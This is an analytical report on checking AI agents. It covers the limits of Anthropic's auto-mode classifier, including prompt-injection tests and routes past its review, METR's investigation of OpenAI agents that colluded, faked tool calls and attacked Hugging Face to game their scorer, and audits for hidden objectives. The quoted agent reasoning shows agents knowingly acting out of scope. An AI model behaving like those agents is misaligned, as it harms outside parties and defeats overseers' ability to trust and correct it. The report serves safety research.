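Let $b$ be the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches (its *recall*), and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.83}{0.0001 \times 0.83 + 0.9999 \times 0.004} \approx 2\%.$$

So about 98% of blocks would stop something harmless. The 10 harmful actions are an assumption, since nobody has published the real base rate. With 100 harmful actions instead, the share of blocks that stop something harmless would fall to 83%.

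Auto mode can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. It reads the reason and tries something else, and the user may not notice. But since most blocks are the classifier's mistakes, the number of blocked actions is poor evidence of misconduct for anyone auditing the agent.

The same arithmetic applies to whole sessions. If a harmless session has $k$ reviewed actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

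$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

For $f = 0.004$ and $k = 25$, that is about 10%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

For the August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

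The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both rejected 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
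| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. In these conditions, adding a human check to the classifier stops almost no additional commands.

Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue well, but even early in a session they approved about five out of six. Some may not have understood the command, and none had anything to lose in a test environment. A developer with a real customer database at risk would probably do better, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

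The study's comparison is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in it. A "clearly dangerous" command is also an easier test than an action whose danger depends on what the user authorised. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant confirmation, but points to the 11% it let through and asks for independent tests.

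Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, auto mode's percentage would be lower without any gain in safety.

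### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

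Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent, Auto-review.

This result is weak evidence about the classifier itself, because attacks against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode off. OpenAI's results are more informative about automated review, because Auto-review brought the success rate down from 19.03%. A score of zero also doesn't mean that auto mode is immune to attacks. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, another researcher reported in late August that his attacks had succeeded in small samples.

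### Tests from outside Anthropic

Sistla and colleagues, who built Tether, ran auto mode on the same recordings as their own monitor. All five work at Google or Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic. They used an open-source implementation of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Rules | Harmful runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
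|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | With policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Default | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| LinuxArena | With policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Total | Default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Total | With policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

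The 9.7% is compatible with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Sistla and colleagues count runs while Anthropic counts actions. By the formula above, 0.4% per action becomes 9.7% per run if each run has about 25 reviewed actions. The runs in Sistla and colleagues' study also differ from Anthropic's everyday traffic, as the gap between the two benchmarks shows.

Adding the policy removed nearly two thirds of the false alarms but let through eight additional harmful runs. The policy listed the hosts that the agent was allowed to contact, and the model applied the list inconsistently. An ordinary program can easily check a host against a list, so a language model shouldn't do this part of the job.

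The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model. A language model might at least have a chance of catching a harmful edit that breaks no data-flow rule.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 requests that left the target or scope unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because the classifier doesn't check every action. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the agents' actions (36.8%) were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the expected command was missing, agents often made the change by editing a file instead.

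The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from different workloads, and ordinary users should not expect either rate. But ambiguous requests are common, and users most need someone to notice that the agent is guessing when a request is ambiguous.

### Harm hidden in a script

Sistla and colleagues also found that auto mode didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is in an earlier tool call, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what the script does. But the classifier can't read a script that was already in the project, because it doesn't receive the contents of files.

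In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. The command deletes only the build files in one project, but deletes the source code and the project's history in another. A reviewer that has only the request and the command receives the same input in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

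A system called Caper combines a trial run like Tether's with a model's judgement. It summarizes the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted, and a model compares this summary with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper undoes the changes and gives the agent the reason. In one recorded case, Caper blocked a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies but read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers.

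To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys files, and 102 matching tasks in which the tool is safe. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks. Caper's developers designed these tasks around the weakness it addresses, which favors Caper. On SABER, a benchmark by other researchers that covers a wider range of harms, the gap was smaller, with harm rates of 6.7% for Caper and at least 14.8% for the other systems. In these tests, auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model, so its results may differ from those of Anthropic's product.

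Caper also loses some of the protection that Anthropic gained by withholding text. Its reviewing model receives shortened tool outputs, which may contain a prompt injection, and Caper relies on an instruction telling the model not to obey them. Caper also can't undo effects outside the machine, so it needs the network off during the trial.

### What an approval by the classifier establishes

The classifier checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, so it is a check on authorisation rather than containment. *Ajar* (2026) demonstrates this. To measure which tool calls auto mode would block, the study had to make the agent propose particular calls. When the instruction to propose them was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call tried. The study got usable verdicts only by putting the instruction in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the classifier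 doesn't treat as the user's request.

Anthropic does limit what users can authorise. It designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, and users who want to allow them have to leave auto mode. *Ajar*'s result is hard to reconcile with that rule, unless none of the calls involved a forbidden action. For other risky actions, the user has to name the specific danger. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the history on the server) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch.

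The best argument for using a model is that fixed rules can't interpret context, such as what the user asked for. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for runtime checks, separates actions that are always forbidden from those that depend on the situation. For example, deleting database records looks dangerous, but it is what the user wants after saying "clean up my test data". A rule can list the forbidden actions, but deciding on the others requires interpreting the request, which a language model can do faster and in greater volume than people can.

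Errico adds a category for actions with insufficient evidence, which the check should defer until someone supplies more. Auto mode handles these less well because it has to allow or block each action, and it asks the user only after repeated blocks. In the misses over "clean up the PR", asking the user one question would have been better than allowing or blocking the action.

The argument against this approach is that a model's verdict carries no guarantee. Sistla and colleagues got different verdicts from auto mode on the same run at different times. This matters because agents try other ways to do the same thing after a refusal, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* noticed. If an agent tries three versions of a harmful action and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.83^3$, or about 43%. Real misses are probably less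 independent, but the example shows why auto mode stops after three consecutive blocks.

Restrictions that a user states in the conversation can also be lost. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads to the shared project, but it rereads that sentence in the conversation each time. When the conversation gets too long, the harness condenses it and may drop the sentence. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee, and warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". A sandbox is still useful because it limits the damage if the classifier wrongly allows an action.

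People still review some actions under auto mode. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Gusto, a customer, switches to checking each call by hand when a session can change live infrastructure, and that a manager at Garner Health, another customer, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. People are more likely to pay attention to a few decisions with obvious consequences than to yet another prompt after dozens of others.

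Like the other checks on a single run, the classifier can't establish the agent's own aim. Anthropic presents it as a complement to monitoring an agent's written reasoning. The classifier may block an action by an agent that keeps a harmful aim out of its written reasoning, and monitoring that reasoning could reveal a harmful aim even when all the agent's actions look harmless.

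## Reading motives from written reasoning: METR's Hugging Face investigation

Many agents run on *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. This text may include a plan, a doubt or a reason, so it is an obvious place to look for an agent's aim. In August 2026 three researchers relied on such texts to explain why hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Those agents were running on OpenAI's test systems, not on users' devices, but anyone who wants to know why an agent on a laptop opened the wrong file faces the same problem of evidence.

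### One action, several aims

Suppose that the agent adding up the receipts copies last year's tax return from `Receipts` into `Receipts/Summary`. It may be doing this to imitate the layout, to compare the two years' totals, or to gather financial documents in one place so that it can upload them when it gets the chance. The copy is identical in all three cases, so we could distinguish them only by changing the circumstances. For example, an agent that needed only the layout would not have copied the return if it had a blank template.

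Let $d(c)$ be what an agent does in circumstances $c$. A record gives the values of $d$ for the circumstances that occurred, $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Any other disposition $d'$ fits the record just as well if

$$d'(c_i) = d(c_i) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

If ten other situations matter, and the agent could do one of two things in each, then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ dispositions fit the same record. So a monitor like Tether, which covers a single run, can't identify the agent's aim.

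Even complete knowledge of $d$ would leave some doubt about an agent's aim, because its actions also depend on its beliefs and competence. A chess player who wants to lose and one who wants to win but plays terribly could make the same moves in every game. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and the simplest combination isn't reliably the right one. To infer an agent's aim, an observer has to assume something about its beliefs and competence.

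An agent can also have several aims at once, each serving the next. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Two observers can name different aims for him and both be right.

### The comparison with courts

One objection is that courts routinely convict people of intentional crimes without access to their thoughts. If a man bought poison, asked about the dose and lied about where he had been, a jury can infer what he wanted. In English law, section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires a jury to decide from all the evidence whether someone intended a result. The jury doesn't have to infer intent just because the result was the natural and probable consequence of what the person did.

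The objection is correct that several aims can fit the facts without being equally likely. But juries can dismiss the unlikely ones because they know a lot about people, including that hardly anyone buys poison because they like the bottle. Nobody knows a new AI model that well, and its training may have given it habits that no person has.

Courts also tend to have an easier question to answer. To convict someone of stealing a car, a court needs to know that he took it deliberately and dishonestly, but rarely why he wanted it. A user deciding whether to keep an agent needs to know why it acted as it did, because the reason helps predict what it will do next.

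Investigators of AI agents have an advantage over courts because, if they still have the model, they can put it back in the same situation, change one thing and see what it does.

### Dennett's view of aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would have questioned whether there is anything further to find. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, and that it doesn't also need an inner item that is the desire. In his view, such attributions aren't arbitrary, because they predict successfully only where the behaviour has a real pattern.

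Accepting this view changes little for someone who wants to verify an agent. "It wants the layout" and "it is gathering documents to upload" still lead to different predictions once the network is open, and a record made with the network closed isn't enough to tell which is right. If two attributions led to the same predictions in every possible situation, the user would have no practical reason to care which was true. Dennett also allowed that two attributions might predict behavior about equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. This may have been true of some of OpenAI's agents.

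### What OpenAI's agents did

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report.

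In July OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task an agent has to use one specified flaw to break into a test program and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the test programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on HPIM, an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

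The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its original reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the agent that wrote each one. The search found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases, and probably the right agent in another six.

Even this evidence about actions has two weaknesses. First, at least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that the agents faked, so those transcripts don't match what happened. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. Second, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but can't rule it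 out. OpenAI could have checked for changes if it had stored hashes of the messages on a separate system as they arrived.

Neither weakness casts much doubt on the main events. The messages and the transcripts are separate records that largely agree, and Hugging Face observed the attack from its own side.

### Answers, or how the scorer worked

The investigators concluded that most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to want information about the scorer, the program that would grade them, rather than the answers to their tasks.

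Their best evidence is that the agents could already generate the flag for any task, having worked out how within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

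The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks. An observer who knew this but saw only the agents' actions would struggle to explain why they kept working for days when they already had the right answers. Their false belief explains it, and the investigators know about that belief because the agents described it in their reasoning and in messages to each other.

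The evidence about how many agents had this motive is weaker. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons it found in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
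| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least $97 + 89 - 100 = 86$ agents had both of the first two labels, so the table can't show which motive mattered more. To compare them, the analyst chose one main motive per agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of attempts for about 30%. If 15 of the 100 agents were wrongly assigned to the scorer and belonged in the second group, the two motives would be tied at about 45 agents each.

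An error of that size is possible. The investigators write that they had no time to inspect the labels in detail and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want the record of another agent's attempt because it contained a solution or because it showed how the scorer had reacted.

Some agents may have had no definite aim. One that became a coordinator of the attack wrote that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it had enough budget left to help others. According to the investigators, agents often had only a broad hope of finding something interesting, so labeling such an agent with a single motive is more precise than the agent's own reasoning.

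As with Anscombe's man at the pump, both motives also served a further aim, getting a passing score by cheating. The agents' willingness to attack an outside company for a score matters most to anyone worried about what they might do elsewhere, and the evidence for it is much stronger. In the 10 to 30 transcripts the investigators had checked for this, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These statements are ample evidence that the agents acted knowingly.

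### The experiments nobody could run

Investigators could test the motive directly by giving one group of agents the scorer's code and another group legitimate solutions to their tasks, then seeing which group still attacked Hugging Face. If the agents attacked mainly to get the scorer's code, the group that already has it should be less likely to attack.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this because OpenAI had deactivated HPIM after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigation's agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had publicly called for investigations to cover that question.

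Differences between the agents offer a partial substitute. One agent set up a script that would run after its own task ended and tell the others how the scorer worked. Minutes before submitting, it deleted the script because it decided that what the others would learn wasn't worth the risk of failing its task. Another agent, which believed it was already disqualified, agreed to end its run early for a similar experiment. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The two cases suggest that agents valued their own score but also wanted to help the others, and were more willing to help when they had less to lose. A systematic comparison of agents that thought they were disqualified with those that didn't would be stronger evidence, but the investigators don't report one.

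### An AI model as the analyst

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They checked what they could, but the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages. The model once missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

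For questions of motive, the worst problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to believe what it read. Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and labelled the change as diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

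Inferring intent from actions, as courts do, works better here than reading the agent's written reasoning. A harmless label on a malicious change is good evidence that the agent intended to mislead, whether or not it wrote about that intention.

The investigators also considered whether GPT-5.6 Sol had deceived them. They noticed no lying but were "not confident we would have detected it". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he doesn't expect that to last. The investigators say that without AI help they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. They are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

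### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasoning

Even a reader who made no mistakes would have to assume that the reasoning in the transcripts reflects what made the agents act. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if the steps it describes match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually check faithfulness by looking for inconsistencies in behaviour, because they can't easily interpret that process directly.

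One method is to plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer. There were six kinds of hint. In one, the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor favours the answer. In another, it tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer.
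3. The researchers keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions using the hint.

Some models would have switched anyway, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose a question has $n$ options, the model switches to the hinted option at rate $p$, and it switches to any of the other new options at rate $q$. There are $n - 2$ of those other options, so chance alone should produce switches to the hinted one at a rate of about $q/(n-2)$. The share of switches that the hint caused is then

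$$1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}.$$

With four options, $p = 30\%$ and $q = 6\%$, the hint caused 90% of the switches. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 18% of all switches, the corrected rate would be $18\% / 0.9 = 20\%$.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later papers often quote a lower figure. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives less than 20%, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives "well under 20%". These lower figures fit many individual combinations of model and hint better than they fit the averages. By any of these figures, the models usually did not mention a hint that had changed their answer.

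The Anthropic team also trained models by rewarding correct answers. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, this made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned to exploit a flaw in how they earned rewards, they generally didn't mention this in their reasoning, even though nobody had penalised them for mentioning it. The team concluded that monitoring a chain of thought can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

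### Plans, motives and later studies

In a hint experiment, a model can pick up "the professor says C" and answer C without writing anything down, but an agent that has to coordinate a cyberattack with hundreds of others for days can't easily keep its plan out of its text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. One study described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* found that written reasoning influenced the answer more when a problem required more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason.

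Other work warns against relying too much on written reasoning. A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that a model can go on writing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason. A model can also describe its reasoning accurately but omit a key factor. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which varied sharply between model families in earlier research. The title of another follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), suggests that no single rate of faithfulness applies to every situation.

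These results support some of METR's conclusions more than others. The evidence that the agents held a false belief about the scorer is strong, because the belief shaped their plans and they had to explain it to each other. The evidence for the split between 60% and 30% is weaker, because an agent can carry out a plan without writing down which of two motives matters more. The investigators also found that agents rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people, but this is only weak evidence that the agents did not intend to hide them, since models often omit things that influence them.

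Many of the agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but a search of all the transcripts found no attempts to manipulate their reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it, which would have given them a reason to write candidly. The investigators suggest that the agents may have assumed this because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought.

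That choice matters because training can teach a model to hide its aims. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models' written reasoning often includes explicit plans to cheat, with phrases like "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised this reasoning in training, most of the cheating continued but the models hid their intent. Anyone who treats reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which outsiders usually can't check. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

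### What a user can read

The investigators worked with the original reasoning because OpenAI gave them access. Nobody outside can repeat the analysis, since OpenAI limited the public report to thirty original excerpts and the investigators paraphrased others. The private version had more than 100.

People who use a commercial agent typically get a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that unrestricted reasoning might be unfit to show to users because it could break the company's content rules, and that a separate model could summarise or clean it up. According to their developer documentation that year, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (from Claude 4 onwards) all provided summaries instead of the full text. Users can run a model with public weights themselves and keep everything it writes.

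A user who wants to know why an agent opened `Documents/bank-login.txt` can read the summary of its reasoning, or ask the agent and get an explanation written afterwards, like the one Muse gave Aten. The original reasoning may have contained a sentence such as "the receipt says to fetch the bank details", which would point to prompt injection. If the summary includes only that the agent "looked for missing payment information", the user may conclude that the agent was over-eager and never look for the poisoned receipt. A summary can mislead without intent to deceive, as the investigators found when GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the attackers' own view of what they were doing.

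A vendor could keep the original reasoning text private and still make it useful in a dispute. The harness could store a hash of the text on the user's device as the model produces it. If the vendor later gave the text to an independent investigator, the investigator could use the hash to detect any changes. The investigator would still have to judge whether the text faithfully reflected the model's reasoning, and could look for further evidence inside the model.

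## Searching a model for a planted objective

Nobody could check the METR investigators' conclusion about the agents' motives against a known answer. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular objective, then asking people who don't know the objective to find it. Because the researchers chose the objective, they can tell whether the searchers are right. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other species.

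### A model that pleases its grader

Much of the later work builds on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a language model to give whatever answers it believed a *reward model* would favour, and not to reveal that it was doing so. A reward model is a second model that developers often use in training to score a language model's answers. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Reward models have biases, so an answer can score well without being good.

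Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) audited the same model again in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They report that it was trained in two stages, starting from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

1. The model read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. According to the documents, reward models like recipes with chocolate in them and dislike advice to see a doctor.
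2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues used the other five biases as a test. Their model had only read about these, but it acted on them as well. A model that had just picked up 47 habits would have had no reason to do so. This is good evidence that they had planted something like an aim, because an aim and a set of habits lead to different behaviour only in circumstances that the training didn't cover.

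Anthropic then gave the model to four teams that didn't know its objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would. The first three teams found the objective, and the fourth did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, examined features inside the model and tried to elicit revealing answers. Marks and colleagues also describe having the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to conceal its objective when answering as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

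The game can't show which kind of access mattered, because the same three teams had both the weights and the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes with this model depended crucially on the training data. In their own experiments, an auditing agent that searched the right part of the data for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost immediately. An objective that arose without such documents would be much harder to trace. The game also lacked a control model with no planted objective, so it couldn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

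### Probes

A language model internally represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it recalculates at each layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one that detects lies, researchers collect labeled activations from honest answers and from lies, then fit a rule that separates the two groups.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the standard form, logistic regression. The estimated probability that an answer with activation $h$ is deceptive is

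$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training sets the list of weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, $h = (1.5,\ 0.5)$, and training had produced $w = (2,\ -1)$ and $b = -1$. Then $w^\top h + b = 3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, and the probe would estimate an 82% chance of deception.

A probe can score well without detecting deception. *Rift* (2026) trained each probe on honest answers and lies about one subject (geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each) and tested it on the other two. Every probe separated the two kinds of answer perfectly. But the lies followed a template, and the researchers caution that the probes may have learned to recognise the template rather than deception.

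Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that probes of this kind also raise false alarms on answers that aren't deceptive. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A single all-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They therefore advise organisations to choose probes for specific threats. This is sensible when the threats are known, but someone searching for an unknown objective can't tell which probe to train.

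### Features

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels in advance. It looks for directions that recur in many activations, called *features*, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. In a common version, it converts an activation $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

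Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

As a toy example of the penalty, suppose each activation has two numbers and training has found three directions: $(1,\ 0)$, which is active in text about receipts, $(0,\ 1)$ for passwords and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ for online banking. The activation $(1.2,\ 1.6)$ could be 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, or twice the third. Both rebuild it exactly, but the strengths add up to 2.8 for the first two directions and 2 for the third, so the penalty is lower for "online banking" alone. With directions that overlap like this, a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activations.

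Features are named after training, when a person or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so nothing in it makes the features meaningful to people. A label can also fit the texts but describe something that merely accompanies what the feature represents.

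### Turning activations into words

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 try to skip the labelling. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for representations that a model is ready to put into words. They measure how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and text position $t$, would affect the final layer at that position and all later positions $t'$. They then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

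$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's output step then converts that estimate into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens*.

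The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score well with biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. It also showed a model internally flagging suspicious search results as a prompt injection. If a similar reading appeared just before an agent opened `bank-login.txt`, an investigator would have good reason to look for a poisoned receipt.

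The lens covers only part of what a model does. It finds concepts that fit into a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues report that a model can still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences when they suppress the representations the lens finds. The lens might therefore miss an objective that works more like a reflex than a plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which describe a model's activations in whole sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the original text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes.

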